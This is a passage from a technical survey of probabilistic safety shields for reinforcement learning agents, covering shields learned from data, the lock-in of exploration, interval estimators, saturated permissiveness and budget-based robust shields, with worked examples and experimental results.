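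The system starts the count for each transition above zero, like the weighted estimate described earlier, but only if the designer considers that transition possible. It therefore uses neither a safe nor an unsafe completion for transitions that never occurred in the recordings. Suppose a situation has four possible successors, one of them unsafe, and each count starts at 1. After 184 recorded transitions, none of them to the unsafe successor, the estimated chance of moving to it next is 1/188, or about 0.5%. With no recordings, the estimate is 25%, and whether the monitor intervenes depends on its threshold and on how many successors the designer listed.

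In household tasks, a version that prompts the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The strictest version, which halts the agent instead, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further.

The monitor's model describes what the agent usually does next, not what each action would do, so the monitor can't single out an untried action to block or permit. The monitor also learns from recordings made in advance, so its interventions don't affect the data it learns from. Brorholt and colleagues instead keep rebuilding their shield from new experience, so the agent must sometimes try actions that the current shield doesn't allow.

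## A shield that updates while the agent learns

Brorholt and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on lock-in so far. In their setting, the designer knows the transition graph but none of the probabilities, and training starts without data. The agent can't practise in a simulator that starts from any chosen state, so its accidents count as real.

The final policy should meet the safety threshold and earn a high reward, and the agent should commit few violations during training. These goals conflict because the agent can only find out which actions are safe by trying some that may not be.

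### The training loop

A single training run supplies the data for both the policy and the shield:

1. Every u episodes, the system re-estimates the model from all transitions counted so far and computes a new shield. It does this for the first time before the first episode, when every count is zero. The default for u is 1,000.
2. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value among those the shield allows. With a probability of 5%, it instead picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks.
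3. The system adds the resulting transition to its counts, and the agent updates its table of action values by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

By default, the shield looks 100 steps ahead and tolerates a risk of 5%. If no action in a state meets this limit, the shield allows the safest action and any others whose scores are within one percentage point of that action's score.

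### From counts to intervals

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators that they take from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Two are already familiar: the weighted point estimate, here with w = 10, and intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality. The default estimator uses linearly updating intervals. It gives every uncertain transition a wide starting interval and a strength n, the number of earlier trials that the interval is supposed to represent. After N trials with k accidents, each end of the interval for the accident's probability moves to

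(n · old end + k) / (n + N).

The strength is 10 if the observed frequencies agree with the old intervals and 5 if they contradict them, so surprising data have more influence.

Action b from the earlier example has a 2% risk of a fall. If its interval starts at almost 0 to almost 1, a run of trials without an accident contradicts the interval, because the observed rate of zero is just below its lower end. The strength is then 5, and the worst-case risk after N safe trials is 5/(5 + N), which drops to 5% after 95 trials. If b causes accidents at its average rate, the strength is 10, and the shield needs about 317 trials, including six falls, to reach 5%. A Clopper–Pearson shield needed 309 trials and a Hoeffding shield 2,944.

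These intervals have no statistical guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that they may fail to contain the true MDP, although they have proved sound in experiments. They can fail because their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 trials of b in a single update, the interval is 0.10 percentage points wide, but the standard error of the frequency is 0.14 points. The interval then contains the true probability of 2% only about a quarter of the time. The misses are small, so they matter mainly for actions whose risk is close to the threshold.

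The Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee, but the theorem of Galesloot and colleagues covers only one shield built from one data set. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the adaptive system rebuilds its shield nine times from a growing data set. If each rebuild has up to a 10% chance of failing, the simplest bound on the chance of at least one failure is at most 90%.

### Robust and optimistic readings

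A robust shield evaluates an action using the worst-case outcome probabilities within the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best-case ones. In either case, the probabilities must add up to 1. Both evaluations assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Interval for its probability | Chance of staying safe from there |
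|---|---|---|
| Pit | 2% to 10% | 0 |
| Ledge | 10% to 30% | 0.9 |
| Floor | 60% to 85% | 1 |

The robust reading gives the pit 10%, the ledge 30% and the floor the remaining 60%, for a score of 0.27 + 0.60 = 0.87. The optimistic reading gives the pit 2% and the floor 85%, which leaves 13% for the ledge and a score of 0.967. With a tolerated risk of 5%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

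The optimistic shield blocks an action only once the data show that it is dangerous. For action c, which always drops the agent into the pit, one fall is enough, because it raises the best-case risk to 17%. The robust shield, which Brorholt and colleagues use by default, blocks an action until the data show that it is safe.

### Why the agent can move at the start

Before the first episode, the robust shield should rate almost every action as unsafe but still allow nearly all of them. Wherever the graph shows that the agent could slip towards danger, the worst case is that it slips at nearly every step, so over 100 steps almost every action scores close to 0. No action passes the threshold, so the fallback applies. It allows any action that scores within one percentage point of the best, which includes nearly all of them because their scores are so similar.

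The most pessimistic estimate therefore produces a shield that hardly restricts the agent. In the experiments, the robust shields relied mainly on the fallback until their first update. The agent collected its first samples in this period, at only slightly less risk than with no shield. However, if the graph alone proves that some action in a state is safe, that action passes the threshold without data. The fallback then doesn't apply in that state, and the shield blocks the uncertain alternatives from the first episode onward.

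The fallback allows every action only if their estimated risks are equal. With the weighted point estimate, an untried action has an estimated risk of 50% if the pit is one of two possible outcomes, and 25% if it is one of four. The fallback then allows only the action with four outcomes, although the agent has tried neither. This may explain a result from a test environment in which an ant has to get past a predator. With the point estimate, the agent almost never left the area around its starting position, but with either kind of interval it reached the goal.

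Another way to let the agent start acting is to give it a shield in advance. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also updates a shield during learning, but assumes that the designer can supply an initial one, so the first safe actions come from prior knowledge instead of unprotected trials. At each update, the method uses one batch of data to propose a new shield and a separate batch to certify it.

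### How the fallback later confines the agent

Galesloot and colleagues introduced the fallback for offline learning, where it can't affect the data. In online learning, it helps determine which data the agent collects, and after the first update it can confine the agent to the actions it has already tried most.

Suppose the system updates the shield after only ten episodes, in which the agent took a six times and b four times without an accident. The worst-case risk is 5/11, or 45%, for a and 5/9, or 56%, for b. Neither action passes the threshold, and b's risk is more than one percentage point higher than a's, so the fallback allows only a. The shield blocks b and not a only because the agent happened to try a two more times. Once a has 95 safe trials, it passes the threshold without the fallback, and b stays blocked.

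The same mechanism can make the agent less safe. Suppose a familiar action has a true risk of 8% and has caused 80 accidents in 1,000 trials, while a rarely tried alternative has a true risk of 3% and has caused none in ten trials. Their worst-case risks are 8.9% and 33%, respectively. Neither action passes the 5% threshold, so the fallback forces the agent to take the more dangerous one. If the safer action caused accidents at its true 3% rate, it would need about 130 trials before the fallback allowed it too, and about 475 before it passed the threshold and the shield blocked the dangerous one.

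Brorholt and colleagues observed this pattern in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane. The agent first found an imperfect route, and the shield kept it there because less explored states looked worse, although they note that a safer alternative may have existed. The robust shield did not produce the safest policies in this task, because an optimistic shield lets the agent explore more states until experience shows they are dangerous.

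### Random steps that ignore the shield

Brorholt and colleagues argue that such failures occur because the shield cannot tell risky actions from those it has little data on. A worst-case risk of 33% may come from 1,000 trials with many accidents or from ten trials with none, but the shield compares only the 33% with its threshold. The researchers found this problem most pronounced with robust shields.

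Their remedy is the random choice in step 2 of the loop. In ordinary shielded learning, exploratory steps must also be actions that the shield permits. Here they may be any action, so new data no longer come only from permitted actions. This removes one of the conditions in the proof of lock-in.

In the running example, suppose a has a long safe record and the shield blocks b and c. With three actions and a 5% exploration rate, the agent tries each blocked action once in 60 episodes on average. The 317 trials that b needs take about 19,000 episodes, so the shield allows b at the update after 20,000 episodes. By then, b has caused about seven falls and c about 333. Nearly all the falls come from c, which the shield was right to block, and c keeps causing them at the same rate afterwards because the shield doesn't restrict random steps.

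In this example, random steps cause a fall in only 1.7% of episodes, which is less than the tolerated 5%. The risk is higher in longer episodes. Over 100 steps, the agent takes five random steps on average. If one of five actions in every state were fatal, random steps alone would kill the agent in 63% of these episodes. The 5% threshold applies only to the permitted actions, assuming the agent acts safely after taking them, so it does not limit the risk during training.

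### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They compared their method with an unshielded agent penalized for each violation and with an agent under the true-model shield, which they call the oracle.

The table shows the final policies trained with the default settings. The reward leaves out the penalties for violations.

| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
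|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | A stationary predator towards which the agent may slip | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Holes between several goals | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | A choice between a safe road and a better-paid risky one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well close to the rewarded checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

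During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the oracle in most environments. The unshielded agent generally had more, especially in the crossroads and gravity environments, where frequent rewards outweighed the penalty.

The gravity environment shows most clearly how much reward is lost without a model. The unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The oracle shield, which uses the true probabilities, reduced unsafe episodes to 4.5% with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield had a similar rate of unsafe episodes, 3.9%, but its reward was only 8.27, less than half the oracle's.

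In the aircraft task, the adaptive agent earned slightly more reward than the oracle agent because it took slightly more risk. It was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The shield mostly used its fallback in this task because the other plane's random movements take more data to learn than a fixed obstacle. In the other environments, most configurations relied mainly on the threshold after one or two updates. The exception was the robust shield with Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes never became precise enough.

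To test the remedy for lock-in, Brorholt and colleagues compared it with a version that restricted the random steps to permitted actions. Under this restriction, the agent settled for the first acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough that the reward did not differ significantly. In the antlion and gravity environments, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

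Even with unrestricted random steps, the agent explored less than it could have. In the antlion environment, it kept to narrow paths, while the unshielded and oracle agents moved more freely around theirs. A 5% rate of random steps makes lock-in less severe, but the oracle's much higher reward in the gravity environment suggests that about 10,000 episodes may not be enough to undo it.

### When to update and how far to look ahead

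The results below show that frequent updates often hurt, even though each one uses more data. Reward is again listed first and the share of unsafe episodes second.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
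| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

Brorholt and colleagues conclude only that no single delay is best everywhere, but in three of the four environments the pattern fits the example with six trials of a and four of b. A longer delay gives the agent more time under the permissive initial shield, so it has tried more routes before the first real shield starts to favour the familiar ones. In the aircraft task, longer delays nearly halved the share of unsafe episodes. In the antlion environment, agents with updates every 250 or 500 episodes ended with negative rewards. In the sinkhole environment, rewards were highest with updates every 500 episodes, which contradicts this explanation. The goals there lie far apart, so the result depends strongly on which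 one the agent finds.

The first update changes the shield most. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, the reward dropped at this update because the agent had learned its policy under a shield that allowed nearly everything. The reward recovered as the agent adapted.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also affects how much it allows. In the gravity environment, the agent earned a reward of 24.61 with a shield that looked 6 steps ahead, and 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 200 steps, the reward fell to 1.24 and the unsafe share to 1.5%. A shield with a short horizon is more permissive because it doesn't account for later dangers. At the crossroads, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead allowed the risky road, which ended in a violation 40.1% of the time. The agent has to follow its chosen road for 100 steps, so the shield could no longer help once the danger came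 within its horizon.

A lack of data matters more when the horizon is long. Suppose a route has 20 steps, each with an action that might cause an accident but never has. To keep the worst-case risk of the whole route below 5%, the risk of each step has to be below about 0.26%. With linearly updating intervals, this takes about 1,950 safe trials of every action on the route, compared with 95 for a single risky step. An agent that follows one route in every episode can collect that many trials, but random steps will rarely produce enough for an alternative route.

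### Whether the shield converges

Brorholt and colleagues state that all three estimators converge to the true probabilities if the agent visits each transition infinitely often. This is correct, but a strict shield can prevent those visits. Whether the condition holds depends on how the agent explores.

The condition can fail if random steps must stay within the shield, as the experiments suggest. With unrestricted random steps, it holds for every pair the agent can reach within an episode. In each state, the agent takes any given action with a probability of at least 5% divided by the number of actions, whatever the shield allows. Every reachable pair therefore has at least some fixed chance of being tried in each episode, and over infinitely many episodes the agent tries it infinitely often, with probability 1. The estimated probabilities converge, and so do the scores over a fixed horizon.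 The learned shield then matches the true-model shield, except possibly for actions whose scores lie exactly on a cutoff.

This may take an extremely long time. Suppose each state has five actions, random exploration picks any particular one with a probability of 1% at each step, and the agent passes through one state once in each of 10,000 episodes. It tries a given blocked action there about 100 times. If an untried state-action pair lies behind two particular blocked actions in a row, the agent reaches it about once. If the pair lies behind three, the agent has about a 1% chance of reaching it in all 10,000 episodes.

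The measured error of the learned models fits this calculation. Brorholt and colleagues averaged the difference between estimated and true probabilities over all state-action pairs, and found that most of the improvement came with the first update. Later data mainly improved the estimates for transitions that the agent already used, which hardly changed the average. They argue that a perfect estimate of every transition isn't desirable, since exploring is risky.

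A designer might reduce the exploration rate over time to make accidents from random steps rare. If the rate in the nth episode is 1/n, the agent still tries every action one blocked step away infinitely many times, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit. But the chance of two random steps in a row in the same episode shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The sum of these chances is finite, so with probability 1 the agent eventually stops taking such pairs of steps. Anything it can reach only through two blocked actions in a row may then stay untried forever, and convergence fails.

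### Collecting data with an optimistic policy

Suilen and colleagues, whose paper supplied the estimators, avoid the conflict by computing two policies from the same interval MDP after each update. The agent collects data by following an optimistic policy, which assumes the best case within the intervals. When learning stops, the user receives a robust policy, which assumes the worst case. Because the agent never follows the robust policy during learning, that policy's pessimism can't limit the data.

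Unlike R-max and UCRL2, this agent can be optimistic about safety itself. In one of the 2022 test environments, the agent has to reach a corner of a slippery grid without getting caught in a trap. While exploring, it follows the policy with the highest best-case chance of success. An untried action looks almost perfectly safe to it, so it tries the action and corrects the estimate if the action proves dangerous.

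Suilen and colleagues tested six environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. In every environment, linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy. A version of UCRL2, modified to output robust policies, was the slowest. In one task, the agent has to advance along a chain of 30 states and often gets sent back to the start. With both kinds of interval, bad estimates led the agent to a wrong choice around the fifth episode, and it recovered within about 100 episodes. With the modified UCRL2, it made a similar mistake after about 1,000 episodes and needed more than 100,000 to recover.

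Suilen and colleagues also mention earlier methods that collected data with a robust policy to keep performance reasonable during learning. They note that this can slow the search for an optimal policy, which agrees with what Brorholt and colleagues later found. *Robust Anytime Learning* can use an optimistic policy for sampling because it assumes free sampling, so traps that the agent falls into during learning don't count against the method. In one of its experiments, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) still samples with an optimistic policy and returns a robust one.

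Even this method doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps trying every action. Suppose it must choose between action b, with a true risk of 2%, and another action with a true risk of 5%. If the first trial of b ends in the pit, b's best-case risk is about 17%. The other action's best-case risk will probably settle near 5%, so the agent stops trying b. UCRL2's slowly widening intervals would eventually bring the agent back to b. Linearly updating intervals change only when new data arrive, so although they can correct an early mistake, they won't do so for b once the agent has stopped trying it.

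Suilen and colleagues did add random actions in experiments where the environment changed partway through. In one, they swapped the probabilities in the chain so that the best action became the wrong one. They limited how much weight old data could have and let the agent deviate from its optimistic policy 20% of the time. Linearly updating intervals was the only method tested that then found the best policy both before and after the change. They note that the random actions were necessary, especially in the chain. A shield would have the same problem if a blocked action became safe, because the old counts would keep it blocked and only trying it again could reveal the change.

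Brorholt and colleagues suggest two ways to bring more of this optimism into a shield. The designer could start with an optimistic shield and tighten it gradually, or direct the random steps towards pairs with few trials. In the running example, choosing pairs only by their number of trials would not protect the agent from c, because the agent tries b and c equally often. The random steps would also have to avoid actions that already look unsafe even in the best case.

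With that rule, the agent would try c about 17 times before the first update at 1,000 episodes and then stop, instead of falling about 333 times before the shield allows b. But bad luck could again rule out b. If two or more of its first 17 trials end in the pit, its best-case risk is above 5% and the agent stops trying it too. The chance of this is about 4%, so avoiding more than 300 falls would bring back a small risk of permanent lock-in.

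## Why probabilistic safety has no single most permissive shield

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues converges to a definite limit, but it doesn't cap the total risk of an episode. If the specification does cap the total risk, there can be several most permissive shields, so it is unclear what a learned shield should converge to.

### Two safe shields that cannot be merged

The agent starts each episode on the left or the right, each with probability 0.5. On either side, it chooses between a risky action, which causes an accident with probability 0.2, and a safe action, which never does. The episode then ends. The specification permits a total accident probability of up to 0.1.

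A shield that allows the risky action only on the left is safe, because the total risk is at most ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the permitted limit. A shield that allows it only on the right is safe for the same reason. Neither shield is more permissive than the other, because each allows something the other blocks. Neither can be enlarged, because each already uses the whole permitted risk. If safety had to be certain, a designer could merge two safe shields into a larger safe one, but here the merged shield would allow the risky action on both sides and raise the total risk to 0.2, above the limit.

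Shields that check each state separately treat left and right alike, so they don't have to choose between them. With a tolerated risk of 10%, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues blocks both risky actions, and with 20% it allows both. The shield of Jansen and colleagues blocks both whatever its setting, because it compares each action's risk with a multiple of the safest action's risk, which here is zero.

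Heck and colleagues prove that for every tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

### What the agent would have done on the other side

The proof uses an MDP much like the example. Suppose chance sends the agent left and the agent proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with any agent that would have taken the safe action on the right, although such an agent's total risk is only 0.1. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow the risky action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. But such a shield also allows an unsafe agent that takes the risky action on both sides.

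Heck and colleagues give the shield the episode's full history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. This doesn't help, because the total risk depends on the agent's behaviour on all possible paths, and an episode follows only one. The shield's decisions therefore have to rely on an assumption about how the agent behaves on the other paths.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent does the most dangerous thing possible wherever the shield hasn't observed it. Let V_max(s) be the highest possible accident probability from state s, and Q_max(s, d) the highest possible one after the agent makes choice d there. The shield credits the agent for every choice that lowers this worst case:

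credit = Σ Pr(path so far) · (V_max(s) − Q_max(s, d)), summed over the choices in the episode.

The shield allows a proposed choice if the credit, including that choice, is at least V_max(start) minus the permitted risk. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions. In the example, V_max(start) is 0.2, so the agent needs a credit of 0.1. Proposing the risky action earns no credit, so the shield blocks it on both sides.

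An agent can earn enough credit if it makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it faces two decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk, and the permitted total is again 10%. The worst case is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so the agent needs a credit of 0.09. Choosing the safe action first lowers the worst case to 10% and earns that credit, so the shield allows the risky action at the second decision. The shield never allows the risky action at the first decision, although taking it and then choosing the safe action would also keep the total risk at 10%.

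The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on all other paths. It adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond the minimum, and restricts the agent to the safest actions when a choice would push this sum above the allowance. With two decisions in a row, it correctly allows either risk but not both. In the left–right example, each side contributes only 0.1 to the sum, so the shield allows both risky actions and the total risk can reach 0.2.

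| Shield | Risky action on the left | Risky action on the right | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Left only | Allowed | Blocked | 0.1 |
| Right only | Blocked | Allowed | 0.1 |
| Evenly split | Allowed with probability up to ½ | Allowed with probability up to ½ | 0.1 |
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 0.2 |

Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield is always safe and that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. They also prove a weaker form of non-interference for the pessimistic shield, which blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. The optimistic shield has a weaker form of safety, since it allows only choices that some safe policy could have made. Jansen and colleagues' shield lacks even these weaker properties in some MDPs.

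### Saturated permissiveness

The shields in the three middle rows of the table have a property that Heck and colleagues call saturated permissiveness. A shield has this property if no safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. They call a safe shield with this property saturated.

The example has infinitely many saturated shields. If a shield allows the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to q on the right, the highest total risk is 0.1 · (p + q). The shield is safe if p + q is at most 1 and saturated if p + q is exactly 1. To enforce such a limit, a shield needs the agent's action probabilities as well as the sampled action.

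Every MDP has at least one saturated shield. The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one, but a linear program can compute one for MDPs without loops. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield does. Every saturated shield allows everything that the pessimistic shield allows, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that the saturated shields have no other choices in common. The conjecture holds in the example, where the left-only and right-only shields share only the safe actions.

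A designer can choose among these shields by stating how much each action matters. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) attached a penalty to each blocked action and looked for the set of permitted actions with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty for blocking the risky action is 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the left-only shield is best. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Dräger and colleagues proved NP-hardness by a reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

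There may not even be a best set if the controller can decide at random which actions to block. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, the agent can wait in a state or leave it, and it must eventually leave. Blocking the option to wait with any probability ε > 0 on each visit ensures this, but at ε = 0 the agent could wait for ever. Every successful controller can therefore be made slightly more permissive by lowering ε, so none is the most permissive. If the controller must allow or block each action outright, only finitely many sets are possible, so a best one always exists.

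### Building a saturated shield from a log

Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide which risks to allow. Their offline construction needs a known MDP and a log of choices, each stored with the history that preceded it:

1. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions in each state.
2. It takes the next choice from the log and adds it to the allowed ones, together with the earlier choices needed to reach it.
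3. It computes the highest accident probability that any agent could now cause. If this exceeds the permitted risk, it removes the addition again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the log is used up.

For histories that aren't stored, step 3 uses the lowest possible risk, which is justified because the shield enforces the safest actions there. The pessimistic shield has to assume the highest possible risk on the other paths because its calculation doesn't account for the actions it will block on them.

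In the example, suppose the log contains the risky action on the left and then the risky action on the right. Adding the left one gives a worst case of 0.1, so the construction keeps it. Adding the right one as well would raise the worst case to 0.2, so the construction rejects it. If the order were reversed, it would keep the right one instead. A rejection is permanent, because allowing more choices can never lower the worst case. After any finite log, the constructed shield therefore agrees with some saturated shield on every choice in the log, but which one depends on the order of the entries. Heck and colleagues warn that useless choices early in the log can keep out useful ones later, and suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

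The online construction starts without a log. When the agent first proposes a risky choice, the shield blocks it and records the proposal. At the end of the episode, the shield tests the recorded choices as in step 3 and allows those that pass from the next episode onward. A blocked action can therefore become allowed without being tried. The MDP already gives the action's risk, so the shield needs the agent's proposal only to identify which risks the agent would take. An action can't stay blocked forever for lack of data, and the total risk stays within the limit in every episode.

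Updating the shield after every step would be faster but unsafe. In the first episode, the shield would allow the risk on whichever side the agent reached by chance, because it would not yet have allowed anything on the other side. An agent that takes the risk on either side when allowed would therefore have a total risk of 0.2, calculated before the episode begins.

### Results and the cost of storing histories

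Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated environments, with greedy, timid and random agents. The table shows results for the greedy agent, which ignores safety, with a permitted risk of 20%. Each shielded entry gives the average share of choices allowed over the first 50 steps, followed by the accident probability. The classical shield allows only the safest actions, and its accident probability was zero throughout.

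| Environment | States | Risk without a shield | Classical | Online | Offline | Offline, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 15 | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% / 12.5% | 96.8% / 12.5% | 73.5% / 12.5% |
| Power management | 797 | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% / 6.2% | 90.8% / 9.7% | 92.4% / 15.5% |
| Drone delivery, small | 1,859 | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% / 16.0% | 65.6% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 5.4% |
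| Drone delivery, large | about 87,000 | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% / 19.7% | 74.3% / 20.0% | 16.0% / 0.0% |

The constructed shields allowed far more actions than the classical one in three of the environments and stayed within the limit in all of them. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield adds a fixed margin instead of multiplying by a factor. It allowed every action in the power management and small drone environments, so the risk there stayed at 47.9% and 24.0% respectively.

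The offline shields were built from a million steps, though in most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. Even a million steps are only a small sample of the possible histories. They amount to 20,000 episodes of 50 steps, and if each step has two possible outcomes, there are about 10¹⁵ different paths of that length.

In the small drone environment, for example, the timid agent's accident probability is 1.4% without a shield, so none of its choices could exhaust an allowance of 20%. The offline shield still allowed only 85.5% of its choices, because it had never recorded the exact histories that preceded the rest. For the random agent, whose histories rarely repeat, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of choices, the same as the classical shield.

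Storing the histories took up to 432 megabytes of memory in the small drone environment, compared with about 2 megabytes for the classical shield. The online shield also slowed as episodes grew longer. In the same environment, it handled about 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes and about 300 with 200-step episodes.

The last column of the table is for a shield that decides by the current state alone. In the power management environment, it needed 26.5 megabytes instead of 391 and allowed slightly more. In both drone environments, it allowed little more than the classical shield, because it can't allow a choice in a state without allowing it after every history that leads there. Heck and colleagues plan to study an intermediate design that remembers only the last few steps.

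### Pessimism that more data cannot remove

The pessimistic shield is computed from the exact probabilities in the MDP and assumes the worst about what the agent would do on other paths, whereas a robust shield assumes the worst about the probabilities.

Both kinds of ignorance can occur together. Suppose that in the left–right example the designer knows only that a risky action causes an accident with probability at most u. A robust shield that allows the risky action with probability up to p on the left and q on the right is then safe if

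½ · u · p + ½ · u · q ≤ 0.1, and therefore p + q ≤ 0.2/u.

With u = 0.4, the shield can allow the risky action half the time on one side, or a quarter of the time on each. Either way, the fractions for the two sides add up to 0.5. Once enough trials have lowered u to 0.25, the sum can rise to 0.8, and as u approaches its true value of 0.2, the sum approaches 1. Allowing both actions freely would require a sum of 2. More data make the probability estimates less pessimistic, but even when every probability is known exactly, a shield at this limit can allow more on the left only by allowing less on the right.

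A log of the agent's choices helps determine how the offline construction divides the permitted risk, but it can't make that risk sufficient for both sides.

This complicates lock-in, because whether the risky action on the right is safe depends on what the shield allows on the left. A left-only shield that blocks the action on the right forever may be a poor choice, but the block isn't caused by a lack of evidence.

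### Three things that convergence can mean

When researchers say that a learned shield converges to the true-model shield, they may mean that it ends up allowing the same actions. This is well defined for a shield like that of Brorholt and colleagues, but the shield it converges to may be unsafe overall or needlessly strict, as the 20% and 10% thresholds showed. Saturated shields have no single set of actions to converge to. Two designers with the same MDP and the same log in a different order can end up with different shields, each as permissive as a safe shield can be.

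A stronger meaning is that the shield eventually allows every safe policy and no others. Heck and colleagues' theorem rules this out for a shield that observes only the agent's choices along one path. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield does allow every safe policy. This is possible because the agent also declares in advance how it will divide its violation budget among the possible next states.

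The third meaning is that the best policy under the shield earns **the same reward** as the best safe policy overall. For a known MDP, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that the best policy under its shield yields a safe policy whose reward is close to the highest any safe policy can earn.

A saturated shield does not always meet this standard. Suppose the risky action earns 10 on average on the left and 4 on the right, and the safe action earns nothing. The best safe policy takes the risk only on the left and earns 5 per episode. The left-only and right-only shields are both saturated, but the left-only shield permits this policy, while the right-only shield limits the agent to at most 2 per episode. Swapping the two rewards would make the right-only shield the better one. A shield that converges in reward may therefore have to change whenever the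 task changes, even if the dangers stay the same.

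## A shield proved to approach the true-model shield as samples accumulate

A shield can cap an episode's total risk without excluding the best safe policy if the agent decides how to allocate the permitted risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that when such a shield uses a model learned from samples, the best reward under it approaches the best reward of any safe policy as samples of every state-action pair accumulate. In their experiments, they collect the samples from a simulator before building the shield.

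### A game against an adversary

The method uses a robust MDP, which gives each state-action pair a set of possible distributions over next states instead of a single one. Interval MDPs are the most common kind. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as a game in which the agent chooses an action, an adversary picks any distribution from that pair's set, and the next state is sampled from that distribution. The adversary knows the history and may pick a different distribution each time the same pair is visited. A policy is safe if its total probability of a violation is at most the tolerated risk θ against every adversary.

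If every set contains the true distribution, the real environment, whose probabilities are fixed, behaves like an adversary that always picks the true distribution. A policy that is safe against all adversaries is therefore also safe in the real environment.

The adversary chooses separately for each pair. A designer who knows that two tiles are equally slippery could rule out some of the adversary's combinations, but finding the best policy under constraints that link pairs is NP-hard in general.

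Let β(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee from state s, whatever the adversary does. It is 1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere it is the smallest solution of a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over μ in the set for (s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′) ].

A computer solves this by starting from 0 in all other states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. If it stops early, the values are too low, and a shield built on them would be unsafe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses algorithms that approach β from above. An upper bound is good enough for safety if applying the right-hand side never raises it.

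### A budget that the agent divides

*Probabilistic Shielding* introduced the shield itself for known models, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend it to robust MDPs. The agent starts each episode with a violation budget of θ. At each step, it chooses an action and declares a budget v(s′) for every possible next state. If its current budget is y, the shield enforces two rules:

- v(s′) is at least β(s′) for every next state.
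- The expected value of v(s′) is at most y, even under the worst distribution in the set.

Once the next state is drawn at random, the budget declared for it becomes the current budget. Since β is 1 in an unsafe state, the agent has to set aside a budget of 1 for each unsafe state that could come next. The agent may also randomise between several actions, in which case the second rule applies to the average over those actions.

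In the left–right example of the previous section, the agent lands on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each, a risky action causes an accident with probability 0.2, and the permitted total is 0.1. The agent can declare a budget of 0.2 for the left and 0 for the right, since ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1, and then take the risky action only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or declare 0.1 for each side and take the risky action half the time on both. The agent can therefore choose among the saturated shields, whereas earlier the choice was up to the designer or depended on the order of a log.

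The budget also keeps small risks from adding up past a set total, as they can under a separate threshold for each state, such as that of Galesloot and colleagues. With a total budget of 5%, a first action with a 4% risk leaves at most (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%, for the rest of the episode. The agent can then take a second action with a 4% risk with a probability of at most 26%.

### Why the shield is safe and excludes no safe policy

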